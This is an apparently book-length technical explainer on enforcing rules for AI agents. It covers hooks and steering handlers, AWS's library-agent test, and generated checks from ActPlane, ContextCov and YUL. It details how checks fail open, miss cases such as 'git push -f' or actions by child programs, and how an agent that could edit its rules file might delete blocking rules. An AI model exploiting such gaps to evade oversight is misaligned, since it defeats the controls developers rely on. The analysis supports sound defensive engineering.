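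### Handlers that crash

A handler can fail before it returns a verdict, for example because of a bug or a lost connection. The harness must then either block the action (failing closed) or let it continue (failing open).

If an intervention handler in Strands hits an error, the agent's whole run ends by default. The developer can instead have the harness block only the action or let it proceed. Strands Agents warns that if the action is allowed to proceed, a broken handler "silently stops enforcing its policy". Uchibeke's hook denies the call by default if the policy service is unavailable.

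Claude Code fails open on most events, which means that an action can continue even if its hook fails. A hook script reports its result with an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success and code 2 blocks the action. Any other code normally counts as a hook failure, so the action continues through the usual permission process. Many programs return 1 when they fail, but a hook that returns 1 to reject a call normally doesn't block it. The *Hooks Reference* for Command Code, another coding agent, describes the same rule.

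Other failures in Claude Code have the same effect:

- If the path to the script contains a typing error, the check never runs.
- If a script stalls before a tool call, Claude Code waits ten minutes by default, then continues without a verdict.
- If the hook is a web service and rejects a call with an error status such as 403 ("forbidden"), Claude Code treats this as a failed hook. The service has to return a successful response that contains the denial.

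Developers can now make these failures block the action by setting onFailure to "block", which works for scripts and web services. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background. It also has no effect on Stop hooks, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

Failing closed also has a drawback, since an outage in the checking service stops the agent's work. The shop would probably accept that for checks on refunds, where a wrong payment is hard to recover, but not for checks on the tone of an email. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests leaving out the script, asking the agent to run a harmless command such as listing files, and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

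## The library-agent test of prompts, workflows and hooks

AWS, which develops Strands Agents, has measured how well an agent follows its rules with and without steering handlers. Clare Liguori, a senior engineer there, built five versions of a small library assistant and ran each one 600 times. The version with steering handlers passed every run, according to Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*. Abib (2026) listed the result in *AWS Weekly Roundup* on 23 March 2026.

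The published results don't include the model's name. In a July 2026 interview, Software Engineering Radio's *Clare Liguori on the AWS Strands SDK for AI Agents*, Liguori said it was GPT OSS 120B, a cheap open-weight model from OpenAI, far behind today's best models.

### The agent and its five versions

The assistant helps people renew library books. It has five tools, which look up the user's card number, list the user's books, check whether a book is active or recalled, renew a book and send a confirmation email. It has to follow four rules:

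- Before renewing a book, check that the library hasn't recalled it and fetch the user's card number. Afterwards, send a confirmation.
- Renew for at most 30 days.
- Use the user's real card number, even if the user gives a different one.
- Keep every message positive and encouraging about learning.

Liguori told Software Engineering Radio that these kinds of rule generally match what she sees people trying to automate in business. She then built the five versions:

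- **No instructions.** The prompt is only "You are a helpful librarian".
- **Short prompt.** The prompt also summarises the four rules.
- **Detailed procedure.** The prompt sets out every step, using MUST, SHOULD and MAY in fixed senses. AWS calls such a document a standard operating procedure, or SOP, and its teams have written thousands of them.
- **Steering.** Four steering handlers check the agent's work, and a separate policy enforces the 30-day limit.
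- **Workflow.** A graph of specialised agents carries out the renewal, each doing one part and passing the result on.

The steered agent apparently also had short written rules. In the interview, Liguori described giving the agent a few general rules as bullet points and using the handlers to correct it when it missed one. If so, the comparison with the short prompt roughly measures how much the handlers add to written instructions.

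Each version faced six scenarios, 100 times each. Liguori scored the runs with Strands's own evaluation kit, which checked the order of steps, the tool calls and the tone. Strands Agents gives these results:

| Runs passed (%) | No instructions | Short prompt | Detailed procedure | Steering | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| User asks for 90 days | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
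| Book is recalled | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| User gives the wrong card number | 0 | 57 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| User asks the agent to be rude | 0 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| User only asks which books they have | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| All runs | 15.7 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 80.8 |

The results in the first column provide little evidence about adherence, because that agent had not been told the rules. It renewed the recalled book every time, which also shows that the renewal tool itself did not block renewals of recalled books.

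### Skipped steps under the short prompt

The short prompt failed in 105 runs. In 43 percent of these, the agent renewed the book without checking its status. The prompt included the rule that recalled books cannot be renewed, but the agent didn't always infer that it had to look up the status first. In 40 percent, it left out the confirmation. Liguori had seen the same omission while trying out different models, and thinks the model treats the task as complete once it has renewed the book.

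The agent failed 43 times when the user gave the wrong card number, but Strands Agents reports that it used the wrong number only about 6 percent of the time. It failed 36 times when the user asked it to be rude, but was rude only about 3 percent of the time. Most failures in these two scenarios must therefore have been errors other than the ones the scenarios are named for, probably skipped steps. The agent failed only 13 times on an ordinary renewal, so an odd request may have distracted the model from the routine parts of the task.

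Skipped steps are easy to catch in code. One handler holds a renewal until the ledger shows a successful status check. Another intervenes when the agent tries to finish before sending the confirmation. The prompt can stay short because the agent receives a reminder only when it needs one.

### What the workflow's score depends on

The workflow passed 96.6 percent of runs in the five scenarios that involved a renewal request, compared with 79.0 percent for the short prompt. It scored lower than the short prompt overall because it failed 98 of the 100 runs in which the user only wanted a list of books. Liguori had designed the workflow's graph for renewals, and it had no path for a plain question.

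Whether the workflow or the short prompt ranks higher therefore depends on how many users ask questions. If nobody did, the workflow would score almost 18 points higher. If half of all requests were questions, the same pass rates would give the workflow 49 percent and the short prompt about 90 percent. The workflow's overall score of 80.8 percent reflects Liguori's choice to make questions one scenario in six.

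A first step that separated questions from renewals would remove most of the failures. If that step worked perfectly and the agent then answered every question correctly, the workflow would pass 97.2 percent of all runs. Liguori considered adding such a step but pointed out that some requests do both, such as "What books do I have? Renew all of them."

Steering avoids this problem because the renewal handler acts only on calls to the renewal tool. When a user asks a question, the agent calls other tools and the handler does not intervene. In the interview, Liguori gave the example of a loan agent that may have to approve a loan or just explain its risk. A rule that requires an income check before any call to the approval tool works for both requests, without a separate path for each.

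In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker (2026), who also works at AWS, is more favourable to workflows and calls them "faster, cheaper, and simpler" when a team already knows the steps. Yet Liguori's workflow wrote almost twice as many tokens as the steered agent. Brooker and Liguori may be thinking of different designs, since every node in Liguori's graph is an agent that writes its own replies. A workflow in ordinary code that called a model only to understand the request and write the email would probably need far fewer tokens, but the test didn't include one.

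### Steering against the detailed procedure

The detailed procedure is also a prompt, and it failed once in 600 runs, although the title of the AWS article says that prompts failed. Steering never failed in its 600 runs. If the two were equally reliable, a single failure in their 1,200 runs would fall on the procedure half of the time, so the test gives no real evidence that steering is more accurate.

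AWS's later accounts leave out the procedure. Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents* compares steering's 100 percent only with the workflow's 80.8 percent, and the figures in Strands Agents' lesson on steering cover the short prompt and the workflow. Someone who read only these accounts would conclude that written instructions can't come close to matching steering.

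A perfect score in 600 runs is also compatible with a small failure rate. Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each run, independently. The largest p that would still produce 600 passes at least 5 percent of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives an upper limit for p of about 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. For a single scenario, with only 100 runs, the limit is about 3 percent. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, an assistant that handled 1,000 requests a day would make about five mistakes daily.

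Even these limits apply only when requests resemble those in the test and come in the same proportions. The 600 runs repeat six situations a hundred times each, so they cover a much narrower range than 600 different requests would. Dong and colleagues found that a model that passes one prompt can fail a close variant of it, so repeating a scenario doesn't test how the model handles variations of it.

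The task was also short. An ordinary renewal needs only a few tool calls, whereas AWS promotes steering for tasks of thirty steps or more. Liguori told Software Engineering Radio that she hadn't evaluated long-running tasks, but she expects steering to suit them because a Python function can search a history that is too long for a model to read. Her argument for coded checks is sensible, provided the ledger still contains the relevant calls, but it remains untested here.

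Results with other models could differ in either direction. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* says that models vary in how precisely they follow instructions, so a weaker model might do worse with the same procedure. A stronger model might forget fewer steps under the short prompt, so the handlers would have less to correct. Liguori says that a small model with steering cost much less than a frontier model would, but the published results don't include a frontier model for comparison.

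### Token costs

Steering has a clearer advantage over the detailed procedure in cost. These are the averages per run from Strands Agents:

| | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 1,870 | 401 |
| Short prompt | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed procedure | 9,879 | 459 |
| Steering | 3,346 | 598 |
| Workflow | 3,116 | 1,125 |

Steering used 66 percent fewer input tokens than the procedure but 30 percent more output tokens, which are priced higher. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, a steered run costs about half as much as a run with the procedure and 42 percent more than one with the short prompt.

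Strands Agents doesn't say whether these averages include the LLM judge that checks tone. The judge runs as a separate agent, so the averages leave out its tokens if Liguori counted only the library agent's. The judge checks both the confirmation email and the final reply, so a successful renewal probably takes at least two judge calls.

If each judge call used 400 input tokens, steering's total would rise to 4,146. That is 78 percent more than the short prompt, up from 44 percent, but still 58 percent less than the procedure. Steering would lose its whole saving over the procedure only if each judge call used about 3,300 input tokens, which seems unlikely for a short message and a tone rule. Caching could also narrow the gap by lowering the procedure's cost, because its text is the same in every request.

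The judge's calls also take time, but the test results include no timings.

### Which parts of the system earned the perfect score

For the 30-day limit, the steered version used the policy engine in AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, instead of a steering handler. The engine checks the agent's tool calls as they pass through a gateway. AWS's *QuickStart* explains that this check happens outside the agent's code, so a fault in a handler wouldn't disable it.

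A developer writes such policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. An example from AWS permits an insurance application only if the requested coverage is at most 1,000,000, and a limit on renewal days can be written the same way. By default, the engine only logs its decisions, and a team has to turn on enforcement before it blocks anything.

The test can't show whether the policy helped, because the agent kept to the limit with the short prompt alone in all 100 runs where the user asked for 90 days. Still, the 100 percent result comes from using the handlers and policy engine together.

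Liguori attributes the perfect score to deterministic checks, meaning code that always gives the same verdict on the same facts. Those checks can't explain the results on tone, which depend on the LLM judge. We can't learn much about the judge from those results either, because the model was seldom rude in the first place. Suppose the steered agent drafted a rude reply in 3 percent of runs, as the short-prompt agent did, and the judge missed a third of those replies. The agent would still have a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 runs.

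The way Liguori scored tone may also favour steering. Strands Agents doesn't explain how the evaluation kit judged tone, but a program can't easily judge it, so the kit may have used an LLM judge, as the steering handler did. If the two judges had similar standards, a reply that passed the handler's check would usually pass the test too.

AWS wrote the agent, the rules, the handlers, the competing versions and the scenarios. The handlers check much the same conditions as the test does. A test built this way is unlikely to reveal a case its author overlooked, though it isn't unfair, because a company would do the same for its own rules.

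### A request with several books

One such case is a user with more than one book. Strands Agents prints the renewal handler and links to a full version on GitHub, which may differ. The printed code, as of 1 August 2026, goes through these steps when the agent requests a renewal:

1. Search the ledger for any successful status check. If there is none, return Guide and ask for one.
2. Go through all the successful status checks. If any of them found a recalled book, return Guide with the message "Cannot renew a RECALLED book."
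3. Go through all the successful look-ups of the user's record. If the card number in one differs from the number in the renewal, return Guide and supply the correct number.
4. Otherwise, return Proceed.

Steps 1 and 2 never compare the book in the status check with the book in the renewal. With one book this makes no difference. Now suppose a user has books A, B and C, of which the library has recalled B, and writes "Renew all of them." The correct outcome is to renew A and C. With the agent using the right card number, the printed handler allows these renewals instead:

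| What the agent does | Books renewed |
|---|---|
| Checks all three, then tries to renew all three | None |
| Checks and renews them one at a time, in order | A |
| Checks only A, then tries to renew all three | A, B and C |

In the first case, the recall of B blocks every renewal, even though this agent is the most careful. Checking A again doesn't help because the entry stays in the ledger, and the message may lead the agent to tell the user that A is recalled. In the third case, the handler counts the careless agent's check on A for all three books, so it lets the agent break the rule by renewing the recalled one.

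This is nearly the same request that Liguori used to show how brittle a workflow is. Nobody has published a test of this, but a detailed procedure might handle the request better than the printed handler, because a model can apply "check each book before you renew it" to three books even if nobody planned for that case.

Step 3 also lets any card number through, including one the model made up, if the agent never fetched the user's record, because the handler then has nothing to compare the number with. The first rule requires the agent to fetch the number before a renewal, but the printed handler doesn't enforce this. The steered agent passed all 100 runs that involved a wrong card number, so it presumably fetched the record each time.

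The ledger already stores the data needed for a correct check. The handler should find the latest successful status check for the book in the request, and return Guide if there is none or if that check found a recall. It should also require a successful look-up of the user before it compares the card numbers. A library that controls its own renewal software could also have the renewal tool refuse recalled books, whatever the agent or the handler does.

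Strands Agents recommends deterministic handlers partly because developers can test them, and argues that a rule that passes those tests will hold every time in production. That is true only for the cases tested. If a handler gets an untested case wrong, it will do so every time that case occurs, so the tests for this handler should include two books with different statuses and a missing user record.

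AWS's lesson on refunds repeats the pattern. The printed handler accepts any successful customer look-up and order-history check, without comparing either with the refund. But Strands Agents writes in the same lesson that the handler also confirms that the refund matches the order data.

Some developers have read the library test as proof that hooks are reliable in general. samfoy's *Stop Putting Behavioral Rules in Your AI Agent's Prompt* cites it in support of coded hooks and promises "100% reliability". One of the post's examples is a rule against force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. As printed, the rule blocks any git push command that contains "--force", including the safer "--force-with-lease" that its own message recommends. It doesn't block "git push -f", the short form of a force-push.

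## Turning written rules into executable checks

The library handler and the force-push rule each went wrong when a developer turned a single sentence into code. An instruction file can contain dozens of instructions, and some can't be turned into code.

### How many rules a program can check

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the instruction files of 64 popular GitHub projects as they stood on 23 May 2026. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people reviewed a sample of 100. The survey counts 1,361 statements (64 percent) as policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project, as in "The backend uses Express with TypeScript."

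Zheng and colleagues then sorted the policies by the evidence that a check would need:

| Evidence needed | Share of policies (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None that a program can examine, because the rule concerns only reasoning or style | 17 | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38 | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event | 29 | "Never push to main directly." |
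| A history of events | 16 | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Zheng and colleagues cite a request for comments on every function as an example of the first group, but McMillan used a short script to check for a required comment.

At most 83 percent of the policies can be turned into checks, and most of those leave out something the check needs. To check "Never modify upstream source code," for example, a developer has to know which folders contain upstream code. Of the 1,127 checkable policies, only 26.4 percent can be enforced from their wording alone. Another 64.2 percent require knowledge of the project, and 9.4 percent, such as "Do not update dependencies without approval," depend on the current task. A developer with only the text could therefore write checks for about 22 percent of all policies. Among rules about a history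 of events, only about 5 percent can be enforced from their text alone.

The survey favoured recent projects that build AI agents, so other instruction files may contain a different mix. In older projects, too, many written rules drop out before they become exact checks. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to extract 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 established Python projects. Of these, 989 leave evidence in an agent's work, and 823 of those are requirements rather than advice. The model wrote a check for each of the 823, but only 294 of the checks decide their rule exactly, while the other 529 approximate it.

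### From a sentence to a check

The rule "Run the tests before committing" leaves out details that an executable check needs. Whoever writes the check has to specify the test command, which differs from project to project. They also have to decide whether an hour-old test run still counts, whether the tests must pass, and which edits make a new run necessary, since a change to a README file is unlikely to break anything.

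Zheng and colleagues print a version of this rule for a real project written in the language Go. It stops "git commit" unless "go test" has finished successfully since the agent last changed a file ending in ".go". Each part of that condition matters, as a comparison with two simpler versions shows:

| What the agent does before committing | Tests ran at some point | Tests ran since the last edit | Tests passed since the last edit |
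|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the code, then runs tests that pass | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Runs tests that pass, then edits the code | Allow | Block | Block |
| Edits the code, then runs tests that fail | Allow | Allow | Block |

An agent hook can apply the strictest version by searching the tool ledger backwards from the commit. It allows the commit if it finds a passing test run first, but if it finds an edit first, it cancels the commit and prompts the agent to run the tests.

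The printed rule still has gaps. It seems to accept any successful "go test" command, so testing one small part of the project would count, even though the message to the agent is to test all of it. The agent could also change a data file that the tests use without having to rerun them, because the file's name doesn't end in ".go". Closing these gaps requires knowledge of the project that isn't in the original sentence.

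### How ContextCov converts an instruction file

Writing checks by hand for every rule is slow. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that reads an instruction file and generates the checks automatically. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, ran the checks only on existing code. The second version added a test with coding agents, which produced the results on 300 tasks below.

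ContextCov works in five steps:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. (Pytest is a tool for running Python tests.) Without the headings, the check might apply to the whole project.
2. A language model assigns each rule to one of four types: commands, source code, project structure, and design principles that require judgement.
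3. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 writes a Python check suited to the type. A source-code check searches the parsed code for a forbidden pattern, and a structure check uses a map of which files import which. For a design principle, it writes instructions for an LLM judge instead.
4. To enforce rules about commands, ContextCov puts a small stand-in program in front of the real one. When the agent runs npm, a package manager for JavaScript, the stand-in runs the checks first and starts the real npm only if they pass.
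5. If a check fails, ContextCov returns the rule that the agent broke, often with a suggestion.

For example, Microsoft's instruction file for VS Code forbids "npm run compile". An agent that tries this command gets back the rule's text and a reminder to check the build task's output instead. For violations in source code, the agent gets the file and line number. The LLM judge can only trigger warnings, because Sharma considers its verdicts too uncertain to block an action.

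When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strictest reading. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a check that blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm prompts someone to write a clearer rule, while a missed violation goes unnoticed. This is reasonable when a developer is there to respond, but when an agent works alone, a strict misreading can spoil the result, as happened when Codex CLI required idempotency keys everywhere.

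Sharma also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person would have to approve it, since otherwise the agent could delete any rule that blocked it.

### ContextCov on 300 coding tasks

Sharma tested agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from 12 projects. One group of runs had only the instruction file in the prompt. In a second group, called reflection, a language model reviewed the agent's work and gave it feedback. The third group received feedback from ContextCov. Sharma set the same limit of five feedback rounds for every method.

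| | Tasks that complied with the rules (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.0 |
| LLM reflection | 50.3 |
| ContextCov | 88.3 |

Surprisingly, reflection did worse than the prompt alone. Sharma concludes that language models are error-prone when checking their own compliance, which explains why reflection did worse than ContextCov but not why it did worse than no reflection at all. One likely reason is that a reviewer that misreads a rule can request a change that breaks it. Each extra round of editing also gives the agent another chance to break some other rule.

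The scoring may also have contributed. ContextCov's own checks decided whether a task complied, so an agent that followed the reviewer's reading of a rule would fail if the check used a different one. Agents in the ContextCov group had an advantage because they received feedback from the same checks that scored them. The paper also gives the same count for reflection, 151 of 300, in two columns that measure different things. This may be a copying error, so the 50.3 percent figure is especially uncertain.

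The 88.3 percent therefore measures how often agents satisfied the checks, which isn't quite the same as following the rules. Sharma puts the precision of the extracted checks at 82.8 percent, so about one in six was wrong. That precision estimate may be too high because the judge, Opus 4.5, had also written the checks, although Sharma did compare its verdicts with human ones. In the first version of the paper, the average project had 64 checks, of which about 11 would be wrong at the same error rate.

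The rules themselves were partly artificial, since a language model wrote instruction files for projects that had none.

Enforcement didn't make the agents worse at solving problems. They solved 57.3 percent of the 300 problems with ContextCov, compared with 53.0 and 52.3 percent under the other two methods. The 13-problem lead over the better of those two could be chance.

### Checks that enforce the wrong rule

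A generated check can run without errors and still enforce something other than the written rule. In the first version of *ContextCov*, 34,373 of 34,374 generated programs were valid Python, but that figure doesn't measure whether they enforced the rules correctly. About a quarter of all the checks found a violation in the projects' existing code. Sharma takes this as evidence that code drifts from its instructions, but an outdated rule or a faulty check would produce the same result.

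The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in research on translating plain language into formal logic. More than 90 percent of the translations were valid in form, but many had the wrong meaning. For open-ended tasks, no study in the survey had a semantic error rate below 10 percent.

Dang and colleagues had two software engineers independently audit 150 of their 823 checks. The engineers accepted 87.2 percent on average, after weighting for the size of each project's rule set. Most of the faults they found were checks that applied to cases the rule didn't cover. Every check had already passed its own tests, which normally included one example that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one that the rule doesn't apply to. Such tests catch programming errors, but like the tests that Codex CLI wrote for its own code, they can contain the same misreading as the code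 they test.

Back-translation can find these misreadings. In the version described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a language model receives the generated rule without the original sentence and explains in plain language what the rule does. The system then compares this explanation with the original sentence. For the printed library handler, an accurate explanation would be roughly "allow a renewal after a status check on any book, unless some check found a recall". Even a librarian who can't read code would notice that this isn't the intended rule.

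*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested back-translation on rules about who may access what. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as permission to read a whole patient record where the source sentence mentioned only one field. Back-translation with the better of two models found 94.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the correct rules.

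Suppose a team has 100 generated checks and 13 are wrong, which is close to the rate in the audit by Dang and colleagues. At those detection rates, back-translation would flag about 12 of the wrong checks and 4 of the good ones. The team would review about 16 checks instead of 100 and miss about one error. Real mistakes are probably harder to find than inserted ones, so the team would likely miss more.

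Back-translation also can't find a rule the system never extracted, because there is no check to translate back. To catch these omissions, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* numbers every requirement in the original text, so a missing one shows up as a gap.

### Rules that code can only approximate

Some rules are clear to people but have no exact test in code. The Django project asks contributors to its Python framework to write each commit summary in the past tense and end it with a period. A program can easily check for the period, but no short piece of code can identify every English past-tense verb.

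Dang and colleagues use an approximate check for whether a commit message is in the past tense. It accepts a message if the leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made" and "wrote". On 3,661 commits by agents, the check's verdict matched a reader's 99.6 percent of the time. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the check accepted the message because of the word "Fixed" in a standard prefix, although the description after it was not in the past tense.

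Other approximations are much looser. When scikit-learn contributors plan to retire a function, they must add it to a reference list. The check only tests whether the list changed, so it would pass even if a contributor added the wrong name. Such a check can still remind an agent of a forgotten step, but it is poor evidence that the agent did the step correctly.

Checks also rarely carry over between projects. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another Python framework, forbids one. If a model bases a check on general conventions rather than the project's own documents, the check could enforce the opposite of the project's rule.

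### One clear rule in practice

Even a rule with a definite answer can take a lot of work to enforce. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook for a single rule, which is to use the latest release of every dependency. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a program relies on. Agents often write an old version number from memory, and old versions may contain known security holes.

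When the agent writes or changes a list of dependencies, the YUL hook looks up each package in its public registry. If a newer release exists and the agent's entry excludes it, the hook blocks the change and returns the right version number. To do this, it has to parse seven file formats from six programming ecosystems.

In runs where Claude Code with Opus 5.5 first wrote an outdated version, it ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 cases. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. The few failures had three different causes:

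- In two Claude Code runs, the outdated entry was in a part of the file that the hook couldn't interpret.
- In one Claude Code run, the agent kept an older version for compatibility. The task may have justified this, in which case the rule was wrong rather than the agent.
- In two OpenCode runs, DeepSeek didn't believe the correction. The new version numbers were more recent than its training data, and it suspected a prompt injection.

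DeepSeek voiced this suspicion in 11 runs, though it usually accepted the correction after checking. Opus never voiced it. *YUL* attributes the difference to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat hook feedback as if the user had written it. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating who wrote it. A developer who moves a hook between harnesses should therefore check both that the block works and how the message reaches the model.

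### Effects after the tool call

Even a correct check works only on the information it receives. An approved command may start other programs, which can change files or contact other computers without another tool call. Agent hooks don't run for those actions, and the tool ledger doesn't list them individually.

This can happen without any attempt to evade a rule, because ordinary build tools routinely start other programs. For the rule about tests, the ledger may then lack an edit that should have required a new test run.

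ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built after their survey, moves enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to start other programs, open files or connect to a network, so a check there covers these actions whichever program performs them. ActPlane also attaches labels to programs and files, and these labels spread as programs and files interact. For example, a program that reads a file of passwords acquires the file's label, and a rule can then stop that program from connecting to the internet.

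A kernel normally refuses an action with a short error code that gives no reason. ActPlane adds an explanation for the agent, such as which rule applied and which command to run first.

Zheng and colleagues leave missing details, such as the test command, to an agent that has read the project. Codex with GPT-5.5 translated all 607 suitable policies from the survey into rules that ActPlane could run, at about three cents each. Two thirds of the resulting clauses notify the agent without blocking anything. Agents can add rules while they work, but they can't weaken rules that were in place before they started. A rule that the agent writes for itself therefore helps only if the agent cooperates, while a rule that the user loads beforehand also constrains an uncooperative agent.

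### What the explanation contributes

To compare ActPlane with other methods, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and prepared five recorded work sessions for each. Two sessions followed the rule and three broke it, one directly through a tool call and two indirectly through another program. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, then continued each session for up to five steps. An LLM judge counted a violation as resolved only if the system caught it and the agent went back to following the rule.

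| | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant sessions handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judging each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4 |
| Fixed patterns for tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8 |

Zheng and colleagues summarise this as ActPlane resolving 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations. The 3.2 comes from comparing ActPlane with its own engine without explanations. Compared with the three tool-level methods, ActPlane resolves 2.0 to 2.3 times as many.

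ActPlane's advantage depends on which sessions were tested. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, and ActPlane gained its lead on the indirect ones, which made up two thirds of the total. If most violations in everyday work are direct, a team would gain much less by switching to ActPlane. The 38 rules were also all of kinds that the operating system can enforce.

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations whether it gave the agent an explanation (77.2 percent) or only a generic refusal (75.4 percent). But after a detection, the agent returned to compliance 97.7 percent of the time with an explanation and 31.4 percent of the time without one. Part of this gap may come from rules that only notify the agent, since a notice without a reason gives it nothing to act on.

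Explanations also seem to make agents obey mistaken checks. ActPlane interfered with 18 compliant sessions when it gave explanations and with one when it didn't. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 errors and were also the main fault in the audit by Dang and colleagues. Checks therefore need to be more accurate when their messages are more persuasive.

Zheng and colleagues also let the translating agent revise its rules after seeing the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve. The revised rules resolved 26 of them. The improvement would probably be smaller on new sessions, since these were the same sessions that had exposed the faults. Still, the result suggests that teams should record missed violations and use them to correct their checks.

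### Costs and remaining gaps

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9 percent to the running time of a recorded series of agent tool calls. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts programs and opens files far more often, took 6.5 percent longer with the same number of rules. The overhead stayed below 8.4 percent with 100 rules. These tests triggered no rules, so the figures exclude time agents spend on retries.

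ActPlane improved compliance modestly on complete coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues picked the 21 tasks with suitable rules from a benchmark of 217. Compared with no enforcement, ActPlane raised the compliance score by 2.8 points and the score for fulfilling the user's request by 9.9 points.

In a separate safety test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, the unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these actions before they caused harm, using rules a model had written from the task description alone. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

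The actions ActPlane missed included writing harmful text in messages and files, and making changes inside a separate service, such as a database. The kernel can detect that a program opened a file or a connection, but ActPlane doesn't analyse the content. Linters are better suited to rules about file contents, the largest group in the survey.

The shop's refund rule has the same problem. The refund request goes to the payment service over the network, and a valid request looks the same at the network level as one that skipped the order check. The refund check therefore belongs in an agent hook, which can consult the ledger, or in the payment service itself.
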